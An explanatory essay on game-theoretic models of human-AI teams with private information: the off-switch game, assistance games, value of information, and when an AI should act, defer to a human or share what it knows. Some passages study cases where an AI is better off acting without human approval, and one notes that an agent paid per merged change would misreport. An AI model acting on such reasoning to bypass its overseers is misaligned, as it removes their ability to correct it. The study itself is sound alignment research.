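# Human-AI Teams with Unequal Information: What an AI's Private Knowledge Is Worth and Whether It Should Share It or Act on It

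## Writing the situation down: who knows what, who can act and what outcomes pay

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Part of it deals with teams, whose members want the same outcome but have seen different things. A person who works with an AI system often belongs to such a team. For example, a coding agent, an AI system that reads, edits and runs software on someone's behalf, has read a codebase, written a change to the login module, and found out whether an old, undocumented library will break that change. Its supervisor has not read the code, but unlike the agent, she knows whether the release has to go out tonight or can wait, and how much harm a broken login would do. The right decision about the change depends on what both of them know.

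Long-running agents make such gaps common, because the supervisor follows the work through the agent's reports and sees little else. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) measures the loss on 37 tasks. A reader of the agent's full execution record could recover 40.7 percentage points more about the state of the work than a reader of its reports to the user. Two people reviewed a sample of the missing items, and each judged that the reports had mentioned more than half of them, but too vaguely.

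### The parts of a model

A description of the situation starts with the state, meaning the facts that determine each action's payoff. No team member needs to know all of them. In this example, the agent's change is either sound or faulty and the release is either urgent or routine, which makes four possible states. Each state needs a prior probability, meaning how likely it is before anyone has looked. Suppose that one change in five is faulty, half of all releases are urgent, and the two are independent. Modellers usually assume that both members know these numbers and the rest of the rules, and that each knows that the other knows them, though this is a generous assumption for a person and a language model.

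A private observation is something one team member knows about the state and the other does not. The agent observes whether the change is sound, and the supervisor observes whether the release is urgent. Both observations are exact in this example, but observations can also be noisy, as when the agent relies on a test suite that misses some faults.

Next, we list the moves, their order and what each member has seen when choosing. The agent goes first and can only write a report, which is either clean or contains a warning. The supervisor reads it and then merges the change (adds it to the product) or rejects it. A message such as this report affects the outcome only through what its reader does next. If the agent could merge the change on its own, this would be a different game, even with the same facts and members.

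That leaves the payoffs. Rejecting pays 0 in every state. Merging pays as follows, in whatever unit the supervisor counts her gains and losses:

| | Change is sound | Change is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release is urgent | +10 | +2 |
| Release is routine | +4 | −20 |

Shipping an urgent release with a fault is slightly better than missing the deadline, but shipping a routine release with the same fault is a disaster. Under the assumption of a common payoff, the human supervisor and the AI agent receive the same payoff from every outcome, so they differ only in what they know.

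### Policies, beliefs and equilibrium

An expected payoff is the sum of the possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Without a report, merging in a routine release has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−20) = −0.8, so the supervisor rejects. In an urgent release, the expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, so she merges. Half of all releases are urgent, so the team's expected payoff is 4.2.

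Now let the agent report. A policy is a rule that says what a team member does after each possible observation. Suppose the agent's policy is to mention a fault half the time when there is one, and never to warn about a sound change. What should the supervisor make of a clean report? Bayes' rule tells her how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. She divides the probability of a fault together with a clean report by the probability of a clean report overall:

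0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.11

The risk has fallen from one in five to one in nine, and at that risk merging a routine change has an average payoff of about +1.3. Her best policy is now to merge after every clean report and to merge after a warning only if the release is urgent. The team's expected payoff is 4.8.

If the agent warns of every fault, a clean report means the change is sound, and the expected payoff rises to 5.8. The supervisor now knows the whole state and picks the better action in each case, so no other pair of policies, one for each member, gives a higher expected payoff. A pair with this property is called an optimal policy pair.

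An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Under a common payoff, every optimal policy pair is an equilibrium, because if one member could raise the payoff alone, the pair would not be optimal. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. Suppose the agent writes a clean report whatever it finds, and the supervisor ignores reports. She learns nothing from them, so she is right to ignore them, and as long as she does, the agent gains nothing by warning her. This pair is therefore an equilibrium, with a payoff of only 4.2. There is also a second optimal pair, in which "clean" means faulty and "warning" means sound, and both members know it. Both codes give the same payoff, so someone has to choose between them beforehand.

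The half-reporting agent, by contrast, is not in equilibrium, because it could raise the team's payoff from 4.8 to 5.8 by changing only its own policy. In a common-payoff model, such an omission is either a mistake or a sign that reporting has a downside that the table leaves out.

### What the modeller has to choose

The private information may be a fact about the world, such as one about the old library, or a preference, such as how much the supervisor minds a broken login. Formally, both are parts of the state. But an AI can check many facts itself, while it learns preferences mostly from what the human says and does.

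The AI's private knowledge may also concern the quality of its own proposal. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a coding agent that proposes to restructure some login code and, on inspecting the codebase, discovers a timing bug that the restructuring will expose. In Tong's game, where requests for review carry a penalty, the proposal comes from a fixed policy that does not depend on what the agent has discovered. The fact that the agent has proposed a change is therefore no evidence that the change is good.

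Common payoffs are also a modelling choice. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, define a team as a group whose members share the same payoffs and have no private goals. If the coding agent instead got credit for every merged change, it would gain by writing a clean report each time. A supervisor who understood this would stop believing clean reports, and the team would be back at 4.2.

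Sending a message may or may not affect payoffs directly. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind no one and cannot be checked. The reports in the login example are cheap talk, but they still carry information because the two sides want the same thing. In practice, messages also take up a person's attention. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Of these, 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another 2 only when something risky or unexpected came up. Yet 12 of the 21 also worried about losing their own understanding of the codebase. The sample is small and mostly made up of seasoned engineers, but it suggests that a model should account for both the interruptions messages cause and the understanding they help users keep.

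Finally, the modeller has to decide how much the human infers from the AI's behaviour. The calculation that took the risk from one in five to one in nine works only for a supervisor who knows the agent's reporting policy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, show that a human who knows the AI's policy and the rules of the game can always form calibrated beliefs, meaning probabilities that match how often things turn out to be true, even if the AI withholds some of what she could have seen. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, consider a human who decides as if the AI were not there. They consider this plausible, citing experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two into each other's thinking. In the login example, such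 a supervisor gets 4.2 however good the reports are.

### Models in which only the human knows something

In the best-known early models, the human has the private knowledge. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how she acts, assuming she acts optimally. The paper turns this into a two-player game. The game begins with a random draw of a starting state of the world and a reward parameter θ, which encodes the human's preferences. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state, act and see what the other did. They receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ.

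The human should therefore sometimes act against her immediate preference in order to teach the robot. In the paper's example, the human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. If all values of θ are equally likely and she makes what she likes best, the robot infers from two paperclips that θ is above one half, and it makes 90 more. At θ = 0.52 those 90 are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. She therefore does better to make one of each, even though this lowers the value of her own output by 0.04, provided the robot takes it as a sign that she values the two items almost equally.

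Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the human and the AI a common payoff, in contrast to economic models of employers and employees, where each side has its own desires. In AI, they argue, misalignment arises entirely from the difference in information, because if people could characterise the correct reward function, they could program it into the machine. This argument assumes that designers can install any objective they can write down. Someone who doubts that will want a model with two payoff functions.

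The same four researchers then applied the framework to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The AI is considering one action, worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer to the human, who then either lets the action go ahead or switches the AI off.

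To derive their result, split the AI's expectation in two. Let G be the probability-weighted sum of all the positive values U might take, and L the same sum for the negative values, with the minus sign dropped. Acting at once has an expected payoff of G − L, since the AI collects the good cases and the bad ones together. Switching off pays 0. A rational human who knows U lets the action through exactly when it is good for her, so deferring pays G. The advantage of deferring over the better alternative is

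G − max(G − L, 0) = min(G, L)

and this is never negative. It is strictly positive whenever the AI thinks that U could be either above or below zero. Take the faulty change from the table and suppose both sides know of the fault, so that only the urgency is hidden from the agent. Merging at once pays 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 20 = −9, dropping the change pays 0, and deferring pays 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The AI defers because the human's decision gives it information about U, not out of obedience. If it is already certain of U, it has no reason to defer to anyone who might get it wrong. The proof also needs the human's decision to be a good measurement of U. If she flipped a coin, deferring would be worth some fraction of G − L, which is never more than the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. For the faulty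 change, suppose she approves it 55 per cent of the time when it is worth +2 and 12 per cent of the time when it is worth −20. Deferring then has an expected value of about −0.65, and the agent does better to drop the change without asking her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

Later papers have loosened the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the AI might hold and any pattern of human error, and proves that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as a game in which one party knows something and sends a message, and the other acts on it. The human is the sender, and her messages are her preferences about an underlying decision.

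### When the AI knows something too

In all of this, the AI has nothing to tell the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote to the off-switch game that the human and the robot may have different information, but in their example the human knows a key fact that the robot lacks. The coding agent that has read the codebase instead knows things that the human doesn't.

That agent could instead have the three options of the off-switch game and no way to report to its supervisor. If it always defers, she decides on her own knowledge alone, and the team's expected payoff is 4.2. If it merges every sound change and drops every faulty one without consulting her, the expected payoff is 0.8 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) = 5.6. As in the original result, she is perfectly rational, the two share the same payoff and the agent is unsure what she wants, but always deferring is a mistake here because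 it leaves what the agent has read unused. Garber and colleagues trace the original result to the assumption that the human knows everything the AI does, and in their off-switch game both sides have private observations.

Real work also runs over many steps. For that, researchers use the partially observable assistance game. An assistance game is a common-payoff game in which the AI helps a human whose preferences it does not fully know. "Partially observable" means that neither player need see the whole state of the world. The definition of Emmons and colleagues has these ingredients:

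- a set of world states s, and a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a reward parameter θ that only the human sees, and a reward function R that depends on s, both actions and θ;
- a set of possible observations for each player, and a rule that gives the probability of each pair of observations from the new state and the actions just taken;
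- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which can give later rewards less weight.

A policy now maps everything a player has observed and done so far to the next action. An optimal policy pair maximises the expected value of the discounted sum

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where Rₜ is the reward at step t. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which both players see the state of the world and only θ is hidden. The general definition is roomy enough to cover reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models: the human sees pairs of the AI's attempts at a task, and her only action is to pick the one she prefers.

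### How hard the models are to solve

The problem is difficult because there are so many possible histories. With two possible observations per step and two actions, a player in a five-step game can face 62 observation histories. A policy assigns an action to each, so there are 2⁶² possible policies (more than four quintillion). With ten steps, there are 2²⁰⁴⁶.

Clever algorithms avoid much of this search, but not all of it. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first published in 2000) proves that, for teams of two or more agents with separate observations, finding the best joint policy over a finite number of steps is NEXP-complete. This places it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases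 most likely take doubly exponential time. The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game in which two agents each learn one position on an enormous grid and must name a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They can play without loss only if their policies amount to one consistent tiling of the whole grid. Emmons and colleagues note that two-player assistance games with partial observation are computationally the same problem, so these games are just as hard.

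A single decision-maker with an incomplete view has an easier problem. It is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and exact methods take no more than exponential time. Pynadath and Tambe prove that a team's problem drops to this level if its members can share all their observations without reducing the team's reward. Sharing everything is then an optimal policy, because a member who has heard everything can still work out what a colleague who shared less would have sent, and act on that. The team in effect becomes one decision-maker, and if its pooled observations reveal the whole state, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. If messages reduce the reward, however, the general problem is NEXP-complete again. Human-AI teams face this harder case because reading the reports takes a person's time.

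Special structure can also make the problem easier. When θ is the only private information, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the robot's current belief about θ captures everything it needs from the history, and the game reduces to a single-agent problem with a much larger set of actions. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) treats teams whose members affect and observe separate parts of the world. If their joint observations determine the state, the problem is NP-complete, which is much easier than the general case, though no fast method is known.

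It is therefore impractical to compute the optimal policy pair for a coding agent and its supervisor over a month of work. People can find exact solutions only for small games with a few moves. The login example has 4 possible policies for the agent and 16 for the supervisor, which makes 64 pairs, few enough to check by hand. Even a one-round game gets hard to solve as the number of possible observations grows. Garber and colleagues prove that finding an optimal pair in their one-step game is NP-hard.

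Another option is to settle for less than the optimum. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers efficient methods by which a human and an assistant, each learning separately over repeated rounds, can approach a fixed fraction of what the best pair of policies would have earned in hindsight. But the assistant in that model sees only the human's action and has no private observation, so the guarantee does not apply to the agent that has read the codebase.

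## Calculating what the AI's private knowledge is worth

Anyone with the payoff table and the probabilities can calculate what the AI's private observation is worth in a game small enough to solve by hand. The value of information is the expected payoff with it minus the expected payoff without it. In a team, this difference depends on what the AI can do with its observation. An AI that can report what it saw may add more than one that can only act on it, even if both saw the same thing.

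The calculation therefore compares four expected payoffs:

- Human alone: the AI's observation goes unused. For each thing the human might observe, find the action with the highest expected payoff, then average over her observations.
- AI alone: do the same with the AI's observation and leave the human's unused.
- Act or defer: the AI acts, drops the action or defers, as in the off-switch game, and cannot send a message. Go through the AI's policies one at a time, find the human's best policy against each, and keep the best pair.
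- Full sharing: one member tells the other everything, and the other decides. Find the best action for each combination of observations, then average over the combinations.

With h for the human's observation and a for the AI's, the first and last of these are

Human alone = Σ P(h) × max E[payoff | h]

Full sharing = Σ P(h, a) × max E[payoff | h, a]

where "max" means the expected payoff of the best action given what stands after the bar. Full sharing never comes out below act or defer, because someone who knows both observations can copy whatever any pair of policies would have done. Act or defer never comes out below either member alone, because the AI is free to defer always or never.

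### The File Deletion Game

Garber and colleagues provide a good test case. A human wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has written code for the job. The code is equally likely to work only on version 1.0 ("legacy") or only on version 2.0 ("modern"), and only the AI knows which. Dropping the code pays 0, and running it pays as follows:

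| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 machine. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files. Compatible code is worth more on version 2.0 because it runs faster there. Each of the four states has a probability of 1/4.

If the human decides alone, she stops the code on version 1.0, where running it has an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and lets it run on version 2.0, where the average payoff is (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. Her expected payoff is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1.

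The AI alone does worse. Running legacy code has an average payoff of (3 − 1)/2 = 1, so the AI runs it. Running modern code has an average payoff of (−5 + 5)/2 = 0, so it makes no difference whether the AI runs it. The AI's expected payoff is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

For act or defer, the AI has three options for each type of code, which makes nine policies. Five of them involve deferring:

| AI with legacy code | AI with modern code | Human's best policy when asked | Expected payoff |
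|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Defer | Run on 2.0 only | (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 |
| Drop | Defer | Run on 2.0 only | 5/4 |
| Defer | Defer | Run on 2.0 only | (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 |
| Defer | Run | Run on 1.0 only | (3 − 5 + 5)/4 = 3/4 |
| Defer | Drop | Run on 1.0 only | 3/4 |

The four policies without deferral yield at most ½, so the AI should run legacy code immediately and leave modern code to the human. Garber and colleagues state that this is the only optimal policy pair.

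Under full sharing, the code runs only where it works, and the expected payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The payoff is the same whether the AI names the code type or the human names her version. Garber and colleagues prove that further messages cannot raise the optimal payoff once one member can send a distinct message for each thing it might have observed. Here two messages, "legacy" and "modern", are enough.

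| Arrangement | Expected payoff | Compared with human alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 1 | – |
| AI alone | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| Act or defer | 7/4 | +3/4 |
| Full sharing | 2 | +1 |

Garber and colleagues give the values 1 and 7/4. The values 1/2 and 2, and the comparisons drawn from them below, follow from their payoff table by simple arithmetic.

### Where the value comes from

Leaving everything to the AI lowers the team's average result by ½, but the team also loses what the human knows, so the drop doesn't show that the AI's observation has negative value. The value of the observation by itself is the difference between an AI that acts alone after checking the code and one that acts alone without checking. Without checking, the AI would always run the code, for an average of (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = ½, the same as when it checks. The observation is therefore worth 0 without the human's knowledge,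 because it never improves the AI's decision, but it is worth 1 when added to what the human knows.

In the login example, the agent's knowledge is instead worth slightly less when the supervisor has knowledge too. If nobody knew anything, merging every change would give a payoff of 3.8. The agent's knowledge raises this to 5.6, a gain of 1.8. The supervisor's knowledge alone gives 4.2, and adding the agent's raises that to 5.8, a gain of only 1.6. In both games the two observations are statistically independent, so the payoff table alone determines whether one member's knowledge makes the other's more or less valuable. Testing an AI by itself is therefore a misleading way to measure what it would add to a team.

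In the File Deletion Game, the human acting alone stops the code on version 1.0 and runs it on version 2.0. Both decisions are right if the code is modern, so the AI's knowledge helps only when the code is legacy. In that case, it gains the 3 she would have missed on version 1.0 and saves the 1 she would have lost on version 2.0. Averaged over the four states, the knowledge is worth (3 + 1)/4 = 1.

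Without a message, the AI can collect the 3 by running all legacy code, but it then loses 1 on version 2.0. Act or defer therefore adds 3/4, while full sharing adds 1, so a way to send the message is worth at most the difference of 1/4 per task to the team. In the login example, a message adds nothing beyond act or defer. If the agent merges every sound change and defers on every faulty one, the supervisor merges a faulty change only when the release is urgent, and the team gets the full 5.8.

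### Noisy observations and Blackwell's ordering

So far the AI has read the code type perfectly. Suppose it sometimes gets the type wrong, and just as often for legacy code as for modern code. This goes beyond Garber and colleagues' example, but the method is the same. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and shares its reading, the human faces four equally likely combinations:

- Version 1.0, reading "legacy": 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2, so she runs the code.
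- Version 1.0, reading "modern": 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 5 = −4.2, so she stops it.
- Version 2.0, reading "legacy": −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4, so she stops it.
- Version 2.0, reading "modern": 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 1 = 4.4, so she runs it.

The expected payoff is (2.2 + 4.4)/4 = 1.65, which makes the AI's reading worth 0.65. The same steps give the payoffs for other levels of accuracy:

| The AI's accuracy | Human alone | Act or defer | Full sharing |
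|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the reading is 80 per cent accurate, sharing it adds nothing to act or defer. The human would now run the code on version 2.0 whatever the reading, so the message that used to stop her no longer changes her decision. At 60 per cent, the reading is still better than chance, but it is worth nothing because it is too weak to change any decision she would make. It has value only above 62.5 per cent, the accuracy at which running supposedly legacy code on version 1.0 breaks even.

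Noise of this kind is a form of garbling, which makes an observation less informative. The payoffs in the table never rise as the noise increases, and for a single decision-maker this holds in general. If A and B are two sources of information about the same state, A is at least as good as B for every prior, set of actions and payoff table exactly when someone could reproduce B by garbling A. The noise may depend on the observation from A but not on the state itself. Economists call this ranking of sources Blackwell's ordering, after the statistician David Blackwell. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of the result and dropped the earlier restriction to sources with finitely many outcomes.

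If adding noise to one source of information turns it into another, a person with the first source can do at least as well as a person with the second, because she could add the noise herself and then make the same decisions. If no amount of noise turns the first source into the second, there is at least one decision problem in which she would do better with the second.

Many pairs of sources are not ranked. For example, suppose a cautious tool for checking code changes flags every faulty change but also half of the sound ones, while a quiet tool never flags a sound change but misses half of the faulty ones. Only a flag from the quiet tool proves that a change is faulty, and only a clear result from the cautious tool proves that a change is sound. Processing one tool's output cannot supply the other's proof, so neither tool is a garbled version of the other.

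Now let the supervisor in the login example use one of these tools for a routine release, where merging pays +4 or −20 and one change in five is faulty. In both cases she should merge only what the tool clears:

- With the quiet tool she merges all the sound changes and half of the faulty ones, for 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.2.
- With the cautious tool she merges half of the sound changes and no faulty ones, for 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

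The cautious tool is worth more than the quiet one, even though it classifies only 60 per cent of changes correctly and the quiet one classifies 90 per cent. If the loss from a faulty merge were 10 instead of 20, the order would flip, because the quiet tool would be worth 2.2 minus what she could get without any tool, and the cautious one 1.6 minus the same amount. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine which AI has the more valuable knowledge, unless one AI's observations are a garbled version of the other's.

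### Why a team needs a stricter definition of noise

A team has two observations, and noise can affect them jointly. Following work on games with common interests, Garber and colleagues define a garbling for a team as any rule, possibly random, that turns the pair of observations into a new pair. They then distinguish two narrower kinds.

In an independent garbling, the noise added to the AI's observation depends only on what the AI saw, and the noise added to the human's depends only on what she saw. The misreading of code types above is an independent garbling that leaves the human's observation unchanged.

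A coordinated garbling is a random mixture of independent ones. For example, a coin toss unrelated to the state could determine whether the AI's record of the code type or the human's display of the version number becomes unreadable. The two losses are linked because exactly one occurs, but neither member's new observation contains anything about what the other saw.

With these definitions, Blackwell's result carries over to teams. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) studies players who share an interest and receive different signals about the state. An information structure is the rule by which the state produces everyone's signals, and the paper ranks these structures by the highest payoff the players can reach under each. Garber and colleagues use one of the paper's theorems to derive a version for the off-switch game. In that version,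 one information structure gives at least as high an optimal payoff as another, for every prior and every common payoff, if and only if a coordinated garbling turns the first into the second. So the optimal common payoff never falls when the AI's observations become more informative in this sense.

Noise of this kind cannot help the team, because a team with clean observations can match the best expected payoff of a team with noisy ones. Each member adds the noise to their own observation and then follows the noisy team's best policy. If the noise is coordinated, the members agree beforehand on a shared random number, such as the result of the coin toss. The expected payoff is an average over random draws, and at least one draw does as well as the average. The members can fix that draw in advance, which gives them an ordinary pair of policies with no randomness and at least the same expected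 payoff.

Each member can carry out this imitation without knowing what the other has seen. This may not be possible with an arbitrary garbling. If the human's new observation depends on what the AI saw, she cannot generate it herself, and the "noise" may carry information from one member to the other.

Garber and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an example in their appendix. The state consists of two numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or 2. Taking the action pays 2 if the numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, and not taking it pays 0. First let the human see one number and the AI the other, with no messages. In one optimal policy pair, the AI acts if it sees a 1 and defers if it sees a 2, and the human, when asked, approves if she sees a 1 and refuses if she sees a 2. The four states, with the human's number first, then give:

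- 1 and 1: the AI acts, for −1.
- 2 and 1: the AI acts, for 2.
- 1 and 2: the AI defers and the human approves, for 2.
- 2 and 2: the AI defers and the human refuses, for 0.

The expected payoff is 3/4. If the human instead learns only whether the two numbers differ, and the AI sees nothing, then the AI always defers, the human approves exactly when the numbers differ, and the expected payoff rises to (2 + 2)/4 = 1.

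Together, the members now know less than before. Nobody can tell 1 and 1 from 2 and 2, and no garbling can recover the original observations. But the only fact left is the one that matters, and the human has it. Producing that fact required comparing both numbers, so the garbling served as a message between the members. Garber and colleagues therefore count one set of observations as less informative than another only if the garblings are coordinated.

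The same thing can happen in the File Deletion Game. Suppose a tool reads the code type and the version number and shows the human only "compatible" or "incompatible", while the AI sees nothing. The payoff rises from 7/4 to 2, even though neither the human nor the AI sees the code type or the version number. The amount of information a dashboard displays is therefore a poor guide to its value. A display that combines what the human and the AI each know can be worth more than two separate, more detailed displays.

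### Games in which information helps everyone

A common payoff is sufficient for information to help, but so is a weaker condition. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, look for games in which all players benefit from more information. Their condition is that, with the richer information, the game has only one Pareto optimal payoff profile. A payoff profile lists what each player gets, and it is Pareto optimal if no other achievable profile makes someone better off without making anyone worse off.

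Bassan and colleagues prove that this profile is then an equilibrium payoff, and that no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more. Blackwell's single decision-maker is a special case. Common-payoff teams also meet the condition, because when all players receive the same payoff, only the highest achievable payoff is Pareto optimal.

The condition also covers some teams with different payoffs. Suppose the File Deletion payoffs are the human's, while the company that operates the AI earns 1 whenever the code works and loses 1 whenever it fails. If both know the state, running the code exactly when it is compatible is best for both, giving the human 2 and the company 1/2 on average. A coding agent that earns credit for every merged change fails the condition, because it would rather merge a faulty routine change that the supervisor wants to reject.

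Bassan and colleagues show that the condition is also necessary in a limited sense. For any set of achievable payoffs that has more than one Pareto optimal profile and meets some technical conditions on its shape, there is a game with those payoffs in which a player prefers an equilibrium under coarser information to every equilibrium under finer information. The payoffs alone therefore cannot rule out that information does harm, though it need not do harm in every such game.

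### What the guarantee depends on

A better-informed AI is guaranteed never to lower the team's payoff only if the team members have common payoffs, or at least a condition like that of Bassan and colleagues holds. Neyman (1991) recalls in *The Positive Value of Information* that when players' interests conflict, giving one player more information can reduce that player's own equilibrium payoff.

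It also needs optimal joint play. The example with the two numbers has a second optimal policy pair, in which the human and the AI each swap what they do on a 1 and on a 2. Both pairs average 3/4. But suppose the human follows the first pair and the AI follows the second. The human then approves on a 1 and refuses on a 2, while the AI defers on a 1 and acts on a 2. The team gets −1 when both numbers are 1, −1 when both are 2, 2 when the human has a 1 and the AI a 2, and 0 when the human has a 2 and the AI a 1, for an average of 0. A team with no observations could take the action every time and average (2 + 2 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1/2. The team with private knowledge does half a point worse, even though both members want the same thing and each follows half of an optimal plan.

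Bassan and colleagues' result does not remove this difficulty, because it compares every equilibrium under the coarser information with the best one under the finer information, and a team may not find the best one. The guarantee also does not cover a human who reasons imperfectly. Garber and colleagues show that if she decides as though the AI were not there, giving her more information can lower the payoff, although giving the AI more cannot.

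Finally, both members have to know the structure of the game, including the probabilities and the payoffs. Suppose that running legacy code on version 1.0 also deletes a folder that the human wanted to keep. The true payoff in that state is −3, but nobody has corrected the +3 in the table. The human alone still gets 1, because she never lets code run on version 1.0. If the AI runs all legacy code, the team gets (−3 − 1 + 5)/4 = ¼, so acting on its observation lowers the team's payoff by 3/4 instead of raising it by 3/4. Full sharing gives (−3 + 5)/4 = ½, which is better but still less than the human would get alone.

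Errors like this one are hard to rule out. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff function in such a model may only be the closest match to what the human acts to maximise, and may leave out some of her preferences. In that case, the calculated value of the AI's knowledge is correct for the payoffs in the table, but the human may still be worse off when the AI acts on that knowledge.

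## Deciding whether the AI should act, defer or share

In the File Deletion Game without messages, the team does best if the AI runs legacy code at once and leaves modern code to the human. Garber and colleagues study this kind of choice in a general model, the partially observable off-switch game, which lasts one round. The state is drawn at random, and the human and the AI each receive a private observation. The AI can then take the action, switch itself off or defer to the human, as in the original off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Both members receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

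If the AI acts immediately, it disables its off switch, so the human cannot step in. An action has the same payoff whether the human approves it or the AI takes it alone, so there is no penalty for asking her first.

### When one member can decide alone

Deciding whether the AI should defer is easy when one member's observation adds nothing to the other's. The AI's observation is redundant if someone who already had the human's observation would learn nothing more about the state from it. Garber and colleagues prove that when the AI's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always defers, and when the human's observation is redundant, there is one in which the AI never defers.

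An observation can be redundant even if the other member has not seen it. Suppose the AI cannot inspect the code and has only an old log file, which gives the right operating system version nine times in ten. The human has not read the log, but she already knows the version, so she would learn nothing useful from it.

The AI can always defer here without lowering the team's payoff. If it had an exact copy of the human's observation, she would know everything it knows, so it would lose nothing by leaving every decision to her. Adding noise to the AI's copy until it is as unreliable as the log cannot raise the best achievable payoff. The noise also doesn't change what the team gets when the AI always defers, because the AI then never uses its copy. Deferring is therefore still optimal. The argument doesn't require either member to know the whole state.

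If the AI can send a different message for each thing it might have observed, it can tell the human everything it observed and then always defer. If the human can instead tell the AI everything, the AI never needs to defer. Both arrangements have a payoff of 2 in the File Deletion Game. A designer can therefore let the human make the final decision without loss, provided the AI's message is complete and sending it doesn't reduce the payoff.

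### When both know something useful

If neither observation is redundant and the members cannot send messages, the payoffs determine what the AI should do. In the File Deletion Game, running legacy code on version 2.0 loses 1. The derivation below replaces that 1 with any positive number x. It extends the example and is not a result from Garber and colleagues' paper.

Legacy code now pays +3 on version 1.0 and −x on version 2.0, while modern code still pays −5 and +5. The AI should leave modern code to the human, who knows the version and will approve it only on version 2.0. Given that policy of hers, the AI has three options for legacy code:

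- Run it, for an average of (3 − x)/2.
- Drop it, for 0.
- Defer, for an average of −x/2.

Deferring is the worst of the three options. The human cannot tell legacy code from modern code, so she would refuse legacy code on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails. The AI should therefore run legacy code if x is below 3 and drop it if x is above 3. At exactly 3, the two are equally good. The team earns 5/4 from modern code alone when the human refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and at most 3/4 if she follows any other policy.

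Legacy and modern code are equally likely, so the best payoff without messages is

5/4 + max(3 − x, 0)/4

With a full message, the payoff stays at 2 for every x, because legacy code never runs on version 2.0. The message therefore adds

2 − 5/4 − max(3 − x, 0)/4 = min(x, 3)/4

| Loss x | Best use of legacy code without messages | Payoff without messages | Payoff with a full message | Value of the message |
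|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run | 7/4 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Run | 3/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Run or drop | 5/4 | 2 | 3/4 |
| 6 | Drop | 5/4 | 2 | 3/4 |

Sharing is worthwhile only if communicating loses the team less than min(x, 3)/4 per task. If the time spent telling the human the code type loses 0.3, for instance, the AI should stay silent and run legacy code when x is 1, but tell her when x is 2. The value of sharing stops rising at x = 3 because from that point the AI can avoid the loss by dropping legacy code, and the message recovers only the 3 that legacy code would have earned on version 1.0. The AI can also halve the number of messages by reporting only legacy code and letting silence mean modern code. Each message can then lose the team up to min(x, 3)/2 before sharing stops being worthwhile.

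Sharing also protects the team if the AI is wrong about x. Suppose the AI believes x is 1 but it is 10. If the AI runs all legacy code, the team gets (3 − 10 + 5)/4 = −½. If it tells the human the code type, the team still gets 2, because she only needs to know that legacy code fails on her version, not how much damage it would do.

### What a request tells the human

If an AI defers only on modern code, a human who knows this policy learns that the code is modern when the AI asks her to decide. Garber and colleagues describe this as implicit communication, in which the request can give her one bit of information about what the AI has seen.

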